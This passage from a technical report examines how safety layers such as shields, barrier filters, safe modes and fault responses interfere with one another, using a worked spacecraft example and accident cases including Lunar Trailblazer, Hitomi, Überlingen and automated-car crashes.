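This definition excludes failures with a shared cause. If glare makes two layers miss the same danger, each would have missed it alone, so neither has interfered with the other.

Interference takes several forms, and the inspector could suffer any of them.

| Form | Case on the inspector |
|---|---|
| Opposed commands to one actuator | The override commands full braking while a layer that protects the target from exhaust commands the same thrusters off |
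| Removing what another response needs | Safe mode inhibits the thrusters that the override needs for braking |
| Triggering another monitor | Full braking draws so much current that the voltage drops and the power monitor signals |
| A race in time | The attitude sensor needs ten seconds to restart, but safe mode starts after eight seconds without a reading |
| Oscillation | One layer turns the panels to the Sun, another turns the camera back to the target, and the battery runs low again |
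| Exhausted retries or fuel | Exhaust from braking blinds the distance sensor three times, and the restarts use up all the permitted retries before a real fault occurs |
| A reset that restores a bad setting | A computer restart reloads a braking strength of 0.02 m/s² after the thrusters have weakened to 0.018 m/s², so the override brakes too late |

Oscillation between layers differs from the chatter of a single backup switch, because each layer may have a sensible return condition of its own.

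These cases are invented, but one response triggered another on real hardware in a ground test of Lunar Flashlight, a small satellite designed to look for ice at the Moon's south pole. McDonald and Lightsey report that the team discharged the battery to near the limit of the under-voltage lock-out, then ran the safe-mode sequence. The lock-out triggered unintentionally after only eight seconds. Safe mode had switched on the radio and the attitude-control unit, which both draw a lot of power as they start.

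The team had worried that the satellite could get stuck in a loop in flight. The lock-out would shut it down until the battery recovered, and the restart would then drain the battery and trigger the lock-out again. The test showed the lock-out being triggered but did not show the full loop. The team requested a software change to start the radio two minutes after the attitude-control unit, by which time the panels should face the Sun. The test campaign examined 135 fault codes and found many oddities, but this was the only problem that McDonald and Lightsey call an issue.

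The team also suspected that a reset might cause a new fault. The satellite responded to attitude-control faults by rebooting the unit, which might have invalidated its clock setting and reference data and led it to report another fault. The team wrote a separate test to check that the response loaded the right values.

### Feature interaction in software

Software engineers have long studied the same problem under the name feature interaction. A feature is a component built to meet a particular requirement. For example, a telephone line may have one feature that holds a second call while the line is busy and another that forwards it to a different number. Each works alone, but the line cannot both hold and forward the same call.

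Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, write such a conflict between features F₁ and F₂, with requirements R₁ and R₂, as

F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ R₁ ∧ R₂.

So running both features together does not guarantee that both requirements are met. On the inspector, F₁ is the override and R₁ is "never cross the keep-out surface", while F₂ is safe mode and R₂ covers power, temperature and radio contact.

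Systems commonly resolve such conflicts by ranking the features and carrying out only the action of the highest-ranked one. Chu and colleagues object that this can be unsafe when both features matter for safety, as when a car has to steer around an obstacle and also stay in its lane. In another of their examples, a drone is carrying a donor organ to a hospital when turbulence drains its battery. A landing program directs the drone to the nearest land, while the path planner keeps directing it to the hospital. Landing may keep the organ from reaching the patient, but flying on may crash the drone.

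The inspector has the same problem. If the override always ranked above safe mode, the crossing in the worked case would not happen. But a faulty distance sensor could then keep the override braking while the battery ran down, and safe mode could not intervene.

Conflicts are hard to find beforehand because the number of combinations grows quickly, as it does in fault-injection tests. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (2022) discusses how to find which features are responsible for an effect, which could narrow the search. It also distinguishes effects that one feature can cause alone from effects that need several. Engineers need the same distinction after a failure, because fixing one response won't remove a fault that arises only from a combination.

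Unlike most software features, safety responses act when something has already gone wrong. Two of them may therefore rarely run together in normal use, so years of trouble-free operation give little evidence about how they interact.

### Why separate proofs do not combine

A proof about a safety response has the form "if these assumptions hold, the response guarantees this result". The proofs for the inspector's two responses can be summarised as follows:

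- If the inspector starts in its recoverable set and the thrusters obey, the override guarantees that it never crosses the surface.
- If the reaction wheels, solar panels and radio work, safe mode guarantees power and radio contact, with the thrusters off.

Both statements can be true without implying that an inspector with both responses stays outside the surface. The override's proof assumes that the thrusters respond to commands, but safe mode guarantees that they are off, so the proof no longer applies once safe mode starts.

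The proof for backup switching has the same gap, because it covers only the commands that the decision module sends. Safe mode adds a zero-thrust command that nobody checked. From 7 metres at 0.5 m/s, zero thrust takes the inspector out of the recoverable set within two seconds.

Sometimes a separate proof isn't possible without an assumption about the other parts. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes a line of cars in which each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the next. Each controlled car picks an acceleration once a second. Computing a shield for each car separately fails for every car that has another behind it, because the car behind might ram it. The damaged car would then stop and could no longer control its distance to the car in front. A shield for such a car exists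 only on the assumption that the car behind never rams it, which the shield of the car behind has to guarantee.

Brorholt and colleagues proved this for a model with identical goals and simple motion. The form of the proofs suggests, but does not prove, that the same kind of gap arises between a spacecraft's override and its safe mode. Simple arithmetic is enough to confirm it in the inspector's case.

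### Two shields with no action in common

Two shields can conflict even if all actuators work and both shields use the same correct model. Suppose the inspector has one shield to keep it from crossing the keep-out surface and another to keep its exhaust from hitting the target. The model has four states, and the inspector can't leave the last two once it has entered them.

| State | Action | Next state |
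|---|---|---|
| Far | Hold | Far |
| Far | Advance | Near |
| Near | Brake | Exhaust on target |
| Near | Coast | Across the surface |

The collision shield's winning region contains "far", "near" and "exhaust on target", because the inspector can follow the collision rule forever from any of them. The exhaust shield's winning region also contains "far" and "near", but its third state is "across the surface".

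In the state "near", the collision shield permits only braking and the exhaust shield permits only coasting. "Near" is in both winning regions because each shield permits a safe action there, but no controller can follow both rules from that state because no action satisfies both. A winning region guarantees that some action keeps the vehicle inside that region, but that action may take the vehicle out of the other region.

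The two shields also let the inspector enter the trap. In "far", both permit "advance", because each rule can still be met on its own from "near". A program that computes one shield for both rules would remove "near" in its first round and permit only "hold" in "far".

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proves that a shield always leaves at least one action available and so can't get stuck. The proof covers a single shield, and the example shows that it doesn't extend to a pair. Brorholt and colleagues therefore call two shields compatible only if they allow at least one common action in every state. A common action keeps the vehicle in both winning regions, so the original argument works for compatible pairs.

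Permitting every action that either shield permits would avoid leaving the controller with no permitted action, but it could break both rules. Merging shields can be unsafe even when they enforce the same rule, if that rule allows some risk, so Heck and colleagues recheck their shield after each addition. The result depends on the order in which they add actions, because a less useful action added early may use up the risk allowance that a better one needs.

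A system-level response can also change the graph. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) models the loss of an actuator by deleting the moves that depend on it. Safe mode likewise deletes "brake" when it inhibits the inspector's thrusters. Without "brake", "near" is no longer winning even for the collision rule alone, so the shield's precomputed table is wrong.

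Conflicts of this kind may be uncommon. Anand and colleagues combine solutions for separate requirements and must compute a new solution when these conflict. They report that they rarely had to, and their tool found the full joint winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games. But the games came from a standard collection of synthesis problems, so the result does not show how often a spacecraft's safety rules conflict.

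### Barrier constraints with no common solution

Control barrier functions have the same problem with continuous commands. Suppose the inspector is 6.875 metres from the surface at 0.5 m/s, and γ is 0.2 per second. The collision condition then requires braking of at least 0.015 m/s². The braking thrusters point at the target, so a second rule limits their exhaust and permits at most 0.005 m/s² of braking within 30 metres of the surface. If b is the braking deceleration, the filter has to satisfy

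- b − 0.015 ≥ 0
- 0.005 − b ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives −0.010 ≥ 0, which is false, so no value of b satisfies both. The thrusters can deliver up to 0.02 m/s², so either condition is easy to meet on its own.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) gives a general version of this test. Engineers multiply each condition by a non-negative weight and add the results. No command satisfies all the conditions if and only if some choice of weights makes the command cancel out of the sum and leaves a negative number.

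The filter would detect this conflict much too late. With braking limited to 0.005 m/s², the inspector needs 25 metres to stop from 0.5 m/s, but at that speed the two conditions first contradict each other at 8.125 metres. For the almost 17 metres in between, the filter can find a command that satisfies both conditions at each moment, even though the inspector can no longer satisfy both rules all the way to the surface.

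One rule requires what the other forbids, so a stronger thruster would not help here. *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) notes more generally that several barrier conditions may have no common solution, even if the command is unlimited and the system is far from every safety boundary.

In other cases, limited thrust causes the conflict. Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, give an example that applies directly to the inspector. Suppose two flat solar panels on the target meet at a right angle, and the inspector flies straight into the corner at 0.5 m/s. It can accelerate by 0.02 m/s² along its path and by the same amount sideways. At 3.125 metres from the corner, it can barely avoid the left panel by braking and thrusting right, or the right panel by braking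 and thrusting left. It can't avoid both, because it can't thrust both ways at once and braking in a straight line takes 6.25 metres. A separate filter for each panel would still classify the inspector as safe. Twice the braking thrust would actually make it safe, since it could then stop in 3.125 metres.

Breeden and Panagou call two barrier functions non-interfering if the thrust direction that helps one most never harms the other. The functions for the two panels meet this definition but still conflict because of the thrust limit, so checking for opposed directions is not enough to rule out conflict.

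Cohen and colleagues prove that pairs of upper and lower limits on a system's outputs are always compatible if the system can steer each output independently and each upper limit is above its lower limit. Their proof does not cover limits on the command itself, such as the exhaust rule or the maximum thrust in the corner. They note that most published results on barrier functions cover only one constraint.

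In other systems, conflicts occur only in rare positions. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) analyses a drone with two barrier conditions that can conflict only if an obstacle is above the drone and exactly along its thrust axis. The drone can leave such a position immediately, but until it does, the filter has to relax one of the conditions.

When the filter finds no solution, the result depends on its default. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of an inspection satellite with six attitude constraints, including ones for the battery, temperature, communication and keeping a sensor away from the Sun. In these simulations, if the optimisation failed, the main controller's command passed through unchanged. On the inspector,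 such a default could send a network's command for full forward thrust to the actuators when the filter is most needed.

To avoid this, McQuinn and colleagues let the filter relax the communication rule when necessary. In one simulation, the satellite then broke that rule after about 1,100 seconds, probably because the filter gave priority to the limit on rotation speed. In another simulation from the same starting state, they let the filter relax the Sun rule rather than the communication rule, and the satellite broke the Sun rule instead, after about 1,800 seconds.

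In 5,000 further simulations from random starting states, 98.32 per cent of runs broke no rule, not counting the communication rule. Of the 84 runs that failed, 49 broke at least two rules. Conflicts could explain that, but McQuinn and colleagues did not trace the failures to them. Many failures began with a reaction wheel near its speed limit, which leaves less room for correction. The simulations assumed perfect measurements and no disturbances, so they don't give a failure rate for flight.

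### What a learned controller adds

These conflicts can occur without a learned controller, and in the collision example the network made no error. But a learned controller may make them more frequent, for two reasons.

A learned controller can make rare combinations of triggers more common. Suppose a collision monitor and a power monitor each signal on one approach in 100. If they signal independently, both signal on one approach in 10,000. Now suppose the controller has learned to save time by approaching fast and correcting its course with hard thrusts that drain the battery. The power monitor might then signal on a fifth of the approaches on which the collision monitor signals. Both would signal on one approach in 500, twenty times as often, even though each monitor still signals on only one in 100.

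Training can reward such behaviour, because a fast approach may score well right up to the filter's limit. The STARS group found that networks can come to rely on their filter unless the reward discourages it. This supports part of the argument, but it is an inference that reliance on one filter leads to conflicts between several layers. McQuinn and colleagues didn't test that inference, since their simulations used either a simple conventional controller or none.

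The other reason is that a response can put the vehicle into a mode that wasn't included in the network's training. Suppose a low-power mode halves the inspector's thrust. The network learned to brake from 8 metres, but the inspector now needs 12.5 metres to stop from full speed. Unless someone also updates the thrust value in the collision override, the override will take over at its old switching distance and also fail to stop the inspector in time.

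The network may also perform poorly when it regains control after safe mode. Safe mode leaves the panels facing the Sun, but the network's training flights might all have begun with the camera facing the target. If the network responds with a large turn, it could trip the attitude monitor and start safe mode again. A conventional controller can have this problem too, but engineers can usually read its rules and see which modes they cover.

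Flight and simulation results are mixed on how well networks handle unfamiliar conditions. InnoCube's network coped with an unfamiliar delay in its reaction wheels, but the retrained version of Shojaei's controller often failed to recover from faults outside the original training range. Both results concern actuator faults or delays, so applying them to a mode change by another safety layer is an inference, although inhibited and failed thrusters produce much the same input for a network that receives only the vehicle's motion.

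## Accidents in which safety layers interfered

The inspector example is invented, but investigators have also found conflicts between safety layers in real accidents. Most of these accidents also had simpler causes, such as a wrong number in a file. As in the inspector example, the test for interference is whether a response would have worked on its own. If it would have failed anyway, the layer itself was defective.

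### Lunar Trailblazer

NASA launched Lunar Trailblazer on 26 February 2025 to map water on the Moon from orbit, and operators lost the spacecraft's signal the next day. Caltech led the mission, JPL managed it and Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft. The mission cost $72 million, according to NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026). NASA appointed a review board, which interviewed more than 50 people and drew on Lockheed Martin's internal inquiry. *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (Melito, 2025) sets out the findings.

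Three automatic responses affected what followed. The first protected the power electronics from excessive voltage; the second, safe mode, was meant to turn the solar arrays to the Sun; and the third handled errors on the data link between the main computer and the power unit. Ground operators were the last layer. Much of the fault protection consisted of stored lists of commands, called sequences, which ran on flight software that Lockheed Martin had bought from an outside supplier.

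#### A false alarm and a wrong sign

The over-voltage monitor's threshold was too low. A power specialist had worked out the right value before launch and documented it, but the correction never reached the final fault-protection documents or the flight software. In flight the monitor signalled four times, although the voltage was never too high. Requiring the high reading to persist for longer before the monitor signalled would probably not have helped, because the threshold was below the normal voltage.

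Safe mode also had a sign error in the fixed angles in its sequence, which made it point the solar arrays away from the Sun. Before launch, engineers had tested the motors that turn the arrays. A positive command turned each array clockwise, as the interface document specified, but the flight sequences assumed counter-clockwise rotation. Someone noted during the test that the two arrays turned in opposite directions. The team closed the note, explaining that the flight software's commands allowed for this.

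The team never used the final flight software to test the whole chain, from the safe-mode command to the final direction of the arrays. Such a test should have exposed the error. Lockheed Martin had made the same error on Janus, an earlier spacecraft meant to reduce the risks for Lunar Trailblazer, but NASA cancelled Janus before it could do so.

Safe mode would have pointed the arrays away from the Sun even if every other layer had worked perfectly, so neither error is a case of interference.

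#### Two sequences command the arrays

The over-voltage response was supposed to stop the safe-mode sequence, but its abort command was incompatible with the flight software, so the safe-mode sequence kept running. When the monitor signalled a second time, both sequences sent commands to the solar arrays. The commands collided and the main computer rebooted.

The designers had therefore foreseen that the two responses might overlap and decided which should take priority, but a single command made their arbitration rule fail. Testing the over-voltage response by itself might not have revealed the problem, because no safe-mode sequence would have been running for it to stop. The board found that Lockheed Martin did not examine what happened when sequences ran at the same time. Money and time were short, and the team tested the fault protection on only some of the demanding cases.

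The board lists among the weaknesses in the fault protection that the design used "two parallel authorities rather than single authority" to put the spacecraft into a safe state, but it does not name the two. They may be the safe-mode sequence and the over-voltage response, which fits the collision. They may also be the purchased flight software and Lockheed Martin's own sequences, which shared the work of fault protection. Either way, two programs could act to save the spacecraft, and neither had the final decision.

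#### Resets that undid the repair

The operators discovered the pointing error and corrected the arrays, but they did not change the settings in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents through a reset. Each later reset reloaded the wrong pointing. The operators also did not correct the over-voltage threshold in time, so false alarms kept causing resets.

The clearest interference in the case occurred when an automatic response to a nonexistent fault undid the operators' successful response. Each response was reasonable by itself, but the automatic reset replaced a correct current state with incorrect stored settings.

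The response to data-link errors caused further resets. Engineers had seen these errors many times on the ground, with a different reaction after every reset. Lockheed Martin treated them as a fault and left them to fault management. In flight, this response took many attempts to work and caused the power system to reset spontaneously. The board also criticises the team's broader habit of using fault management to control power-supply behaviour whose root cause nobody knew.

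Eventually the spacecraft reached its limit on reboots. The board lists this among the root causes but does not describe what the computer did next. Such a limit prevents endless retries, but each unnecessary reboot leaves fewer for later faults. The board attributes one reboot to the conflict between the two sequences and suspects that a power supply reset caused another.

#### The radio

When the power unit reset, all its switches opened and the radio lost power. The communications software's state then no longer matched the radio's actual state, and the radio restarted in the wrong configuration. For four hours the operators could detect the radio's carrier, the plain radio wave to which a spacecraft adds its data, but they could not send commands or receive telemetry.

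By then they had prepared commands to turn the arrays to the Sun, and files to correct safe mode and the over-voltage limits. The third time the radio came up after a reset, its configuration was right, but it lost power within five minutes because the battery was nearly empty.

The search for the spacecraft lasted months. *Lunar Trailblazer Spacecraft Tracking and Mission Recovery Attempt* (Ehlmann, Bellerose and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used telescopes and radar to work out how the spacecraft was spinning and estimate when sunlight might reach its panels again. The team ended the recovery attempt on 6 July 2025.

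#### What the board concluded

The board blamed a combination of erroneous fault-management actions and the pointing error. It judged that the team could have recovered from any single anomaly, given enough time. It agreed with five root causes that Lockheed Martin's inquiry had identified and added the radio as a sixth. The board did not sort the causes into defects and interference, so the second column below is an interpretation.

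| Root cause | Defect in one layer, or interference? |
|---|---|
| Safe mode pointed the arrays away from the Sun | Defect |
| The over-voltage threshold was wrong | Defect |
| The safe-mode and over-voltage sequences collided | Interference, which a defective abort command allowed |
| The response to data-link errors reset the power system | Defect, and interference where a reset undid the operators' correction |
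| Fault management reached the reboot limit | Interference, because earlier responses used up the reboots |
| The radio came up in the wrong configuration | Interference, because a power reset blocked the operators' commands |

The two plain defects arguably explain most of the loss. With the right threshold, the four false alarms would not have happened, and the collision probably would not have either. With the right sign, the battery would have kept charging and the operators would have had more time. Ordinary checks could have caught both mistakes, and many of the board's findings concern why nobody did those checks. The launch date had moved forward, important posts were vacant for long periods, and the team focused on hardware failures it already knew about.

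This is a strong objection to blaming the architecture alone. But the faulty abort command would have remained in the software and failed in the first real over-voltage during safe mode. The defects endangered the spacecraft, but the operators found the pointing error and corrected it. That correction would have held if the resets had not interfered, and it could have saved the spacecraft.

The operators were unsure of Lunar Trailblazer's state because it did not report a count of the commands it had received, as Lockheed Martin's earlier spacecraft had. The flight software was a "black box" to the operators, who came from JPL and Caltech. The mission had no formal team for handling anomalies, and some people worked shifts of more than 24 hours. The board found that the mission's operations rehearsals did not prepare the team for faults that set off other faults.

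### Hitomi

The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), an investigation by JAXA, the space agency that ran the mission, traces the loss to a slow drift that several protective rules failed to stop and the last rule made worse. The satellite could not play back its data recorder, so JAXA estimated some steps and checked them with simulations.

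The Hitomi satellite's gyroscopes measured how fast it turned, with a small steady error called a bias. Its attitude software estimated this bias using a star tracker, which measured the satellite's direction from the positions of stars. After each large turn, the software restarted the estimate, which then ran high for a short time until star tracker readings brought it down.

On 26 March the tracker dropped out just after the restart, and the bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The satellite was not rotating, but the software calculated that it was. It used the reaction wheels to stop the supposed rotation, and this made the satellite rotate.

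The tracker was working again about four minutes later. But to filter out occasional noisy readings, the software ignored any tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the error in that estimate reached one degree in 2.8 minutes. The software therefore rejected the tracker's correct readings for hours, although no other data could have corrected the estimate.

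#### A check that used the same wrong estimate

Another layer should have put the satellite into a safe state once the Sun was too far from its expected direction. That layer calculated the Sun's direction from the same wrong attitude estimate, so it did not detect the deviation. Hitomi carried a Sun sensor that could have revealed the error, but the designers left it out of the check because it measured reliably over only 20 degrees, whereas normal observations allowed 30. They feared that including it would interrupt observations needlessly, and the project wanted continuous observation.

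This was a shared cause of failure rather than interference between the layers. The designers had also considered an automatic alarm for tracker readings that went unused for too long, but decided that operators could watch for this instead. The operators did not receive adequate instructions for doing so.

As the satellite turned, its wheels accumulated angular momentum. The electromagnets that normally unload the wheels by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field also relied on the wrong attitude estimate, so the unloading failed. In the last telemetry, the momentum was 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to the limit of 120. JAXA concludes that the wheels then passed the limit and that the software switched to a safe hold that used thrusters.

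#### The last response

The settings for this thruster mode were wrong. The team had uploaded them four weeks earlier, after Hitomi extended a long boom that changed the satellite's shape. An operator at a support company had left minus signs on numbers that the next program needed to be positive. He was doing the job for the first time, with tools that had no manual. Nobody ran the new values through the simulator, and JAXA did not check that anyone had.

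With these settings, the thrusters sped up the satellite's rotation when they should have slowed it. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would break off at their bases if the satellite spun at about 150 degrees per second, roughly 25,000 times the rate of the original drift. It estimates that the satellite broke up about half an hour after the thruster mode began.

The final failure again came from a defect in one layer, since the thruster mode would have been dangerous whenever it ran. Interference between layers helped trigger that mode. The rejection rule kept the wheels countering a rotation that did not exist, and the momentum that built up in them activated the thrusters. According to JAXA, if the check had included a wide-angle Sun sensor, then once the Sun was more than 30 degrees off, the software could have entered a milder safe hold that used only the wheels. This would have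 switched to the spare computer and reset the bias, and the electromagnets could then have unloaded the wheels.

If the Sun was straight ahead when the drift began, the drift would have reached 30 degrees after about 83 minutes. The thruster mode began almost six hours after the drift did. By then the trigger was the wheels' momentum, and Hitomi was designed to switch straight from the wheel-based safe hold to the thrusters in that case. The design did escalate from mild to severe responses, but this trigger left no time for the mild response to work.

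JAXA drew three technical lessons for its other satellites. Software should not reject a star tracker for long periods. Checks for a wrong attitude should use independent measurements, such as a Sun sensor or the power from the solar panels. Operators should use settings verified before launch where they can, and test any others in a simulator before sending them. JAXA also decided to separate the jobs of project manager and chief scientist, because the project had put observing time ahead of the satellite's safety.

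Nine years later, Lunar Trailblazer also had a sign error in a last-resort response. In both cases, the team had not run the test that would have caught the error. Engineers have a reason to neglect such responses, since they hope never to use them.

### Überlingen

Aviation also keeps aircraft apart in layers, starting with radio instructions from ground controllers. An onboard system called TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and, if the controllers' instructions fail, issues a spoken advisory to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

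On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The onboard collision avoidance systems (TCAS) then advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the advisory, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided near Überlingen at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the Boeing's advisory, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

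The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, an appendix to the official investigation, gives a second-by-second record of the cockpit conversation. One crew member said the advisory was to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew told the controller about their own descent only 13 seconds before the collision. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb faster.

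*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal bureau of air accident investigation (BFU), names two immediate causes: the controller did not notice the danger in time, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. The BFU found as an underlying cause that TCAS had not been properly integrated into aviation. The rules for it from international and national authorities, operators and the manufacturer were incomplete and partly contradictory. The air traffic control company had also for years tolerated having only one controller work at night while a colleague rested.

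Of the accidents in this group, Überlingen best fits the definition of interference. The Tupolev had descended about 1,110 feet by the time of the collision. If the Boeing had stayed at its original height, the aircraft would have missed each other by roughly that distance. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. Either layer alone would probably have prevented the collision. This inference from the recorded heights assumes that the Tupolev would have descended in the same way without TCAS. The controller had already failed to keep the prescribed separation, but his instruction could still have prevented a collision.

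TCAS did have an arbitration rule, in principle. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's view that the system's design allows crews only to follow an advisory once it is issued. Following it may require them to depart from a controller's instruction or the right-of-way rules. Such a rule protects crews only if both have learned it and no other rule contradicts it. It was especially dangerous for only one crew to obey because the two TCAS units coordinated their advisories, and the Boeing's advisory to descend was safe only if the Tupolev did not also descend.

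### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018 a Volvo test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had three layers of protection against a collision: the driving system could brake, a human operator sat behind the wheel, and Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was factory-installed.

Uber disabled the car's factory automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, which prevented conflicts between the two layers. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash gives two reasons: the systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no rule for which command to obey if both systems ordered braking. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigators, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants and greatly reduced the impact speed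 in the other three.

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking by one second so that false alarms would not make the car brake needlessly. At about 40 mph, a car travels 18 metres in one second, and when the delay ended it was too late to avoid her.

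The delay served the same purpose as persistence in a spacecraft monitor, but it used up nearly all the remaining time. Uber relied on the operator to intervene during the delay. The board named as the probable cause her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also blamed Uber's weak safety culture.

In Tempe, one rule blocked the system's own response, and the layer that might have acted instead was off because of an unresolved conflict. Unlike those on Lunar Trailblazer, the safety layers did not conflict with each other during the accident. The case illustrates what can happen when designers remove a layer without replacing its function.

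### The pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but the car should stay where it is if somebody may be under it. Cruise's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. In a recall report to the US road safety regulator that November, Cruise attributed the behaviour to its collision-detection software, and it changed that software so that the car would remain stationary in such a case.

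The pull-over response undid the emergency stop by setting the car moving again after it had come to rest. The two responses did interfere, but the software's misclassification of the collision explains more of what happened. The pull-over was based on that mistake and would have been the wrong choice whatever response came before it. Ranking "stay put" above "pull over" would have prevented the dragging only if the software had recognised that the car needed to stay put, or had treated uncertainty about the pedestrian's position as a reason not to move.

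### Learned components and missing denominators

Three of these five accidents involved no learned component. Engineers had written the rules in Lunar Trailblazer's sequences, Hitomi's attitude software and TCAS. Replacing a network with conventional code would therefore not rule out interference between safety layers.

Both cars used learned perception. In Tempe, the system's unstable classification of the pedestrian contributed directly to the accident by delaying its recognition of the danger. Unreliable perception also contributed indirectly, because Uber had added the one-second delay to cope with false alarms. In San Francisco, the software misjudged the collision, but Cruise's recall report does not establish whether a trained network or a written rule made the mistake. Neither car had a verified shield or backup controller of the kind tested on satellites, so the accidents give no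 direct evidence about how such filters behave around a learned controller.

These five accidents also cannot show how often safety layers interfere. They were chosen because safety layers played a part in them, so all five involve such a problem, however rare it may be. Calculating a rate would require the number of missions, flights or miles during which two responses could have conflicted, including the times when they did and no harm followed. Few organisations record those figures. The harmless conflict between two filters on the STARS laboratory drone is known only because the researchers wrote about it.

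The public record is incomplete even for losses. NASA released the Lunar Trailblazer findings about six months after the date on the report, and only after NPR had filed a freedom-of-information request. Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure* (2026) criticises the agency for not publishing them through its own channels. Until the release, a count based on public reports would have omitted this accident or listed it as a spacecraft that had lost power.

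## Ways to coordinate safety layers

In the worked example of the inspector's collision, safe mode switches off the thrusters when the inspector is 10 metres from the keep-out surface and moving at 0.5 m/s. This happens five seconds before the collision override commands full braking. A good coordination scheme would stop the inspector before starting safe mode.

### One authority with a fixed ranking

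In the simplest scheme, the layers send every request to one program, the arbiter, instead of commanding the actuators themselves. If several requests arrive together, the arbiter carries out the highest-ranked one. This prevents two responses from sending opposed commands to the same thruster. Lunar Trailblazer, where several authorities acted in parallel, lacked this protection.

The current edition of the aviation standard for runtime assurance, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), uses a similar design. A safety monitor selects either the main controller or a backup, and a switch passes on only that output. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes this edition as it stood shortly before publication. The safety monitor can consist of several smaller monitors that each recommend a response. Designers must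 supply a clear priority rule, but they can choose the rule. The paper ends with a call for more detailed research on arbitration.

Ranking the override above safe mode is not enough to protect the inspector. At 10 metres only safe mode has made a request, so the arbiter grants it and the thrusters shut down. Five seconds later the override makes its higher-ranked request, and the arbiter has to switch the thrusters back on. If that takes four seconds, braking starts at 5.5 metres and the inspector crosses the surface at about 0.17 m/s.

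The arbiter therefore has to check whether a response would disable something that a higher-ranked response may soon need. It also has to keep the request it rejected, or safe mode would never start after the inspector stopped. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the standard's editors discussed whether the monitor should account for whether each backup is available, but left this out of the requirements because they considered it specific to each implementation.

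### The most restrictive command

An arbiter can also compare the commands themselves and choose the most cautious one. Chu and colleagues describe this as an existing way to resolve conflicts between features that change the same variable. If two features in a car set speed limits of 50 and 30 km/h, the car drives at 30, which satisfies both limits.

Applying the lowest limit works whenever each rule sets an upper limit on the same quantity, because the lowest limit satisfies every rule. For example, two collision monitors on the inspector might limit its acceleration towards the target to at most −0.01 and −0.02 m/s². Full braking, at −0.02 m/s², satisfies both.

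Safe mode requires exactly zero thrust, not an upper limit of this kind. An arbiter that treats the smallest thrust as the most restrictive command will choose zero over full braking, and the inspector will drift across the surface. The method fails here because doing nothing is dangerous for a vehicle already moving towards an obstacle.

### Ranking by time to harm

A ranking can also change with the situation. Suppose the arbiter estimates how long each response takes and how much time is left before it must start. It can run response A before response B if, by these estimates, A can still start in time and will finish by the time B must start.

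At 10 metres and 0.5 m/s, the inspector has to start braking within 7.5 seconds, and braking takes 25 seconds. Suppose turning the panels to the Sun takes 90 seconds and the battery will last 20 minutes, so the turn has to start within 1,110 seconds. If the inspector brakes first, it has plenty of time left for the turn. If it turns first, it will be too late to brake, even if the arbiter can switch the thrusters back on after the turn.

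The arbiter has to compare both orders of two responses, because starting with the more urgent one can make the other start too late. Suppose one response must start within 10 seconds and takes 30 seconds, and another must start within 12 seconds and takes one second. Running the shorter response first lets both start on time, but running the longer one first makes the shorter one miss its deadline.

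Sometimes neither order keeps the inspector from crossing the surface. With only 20 seconds of battery left, it can slow to 0.1 m/s before it loses power 4 metres from the surface, and it crosses 40 seconds later. Braking first is still better, because the inspector then crosses with a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it would have at full speed.

The estimates can also be wrong. If the distance sensor has frozen at 60 metres, the arbiter calculates that braking can wait 107.5 seconds, which appears to leave time for the turn. Small errors can make the arbiter alternate between two almost equally urgent responses, so it needs a rule for when it may interrupt a response that has started.

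### Collision avoidance in aircraft

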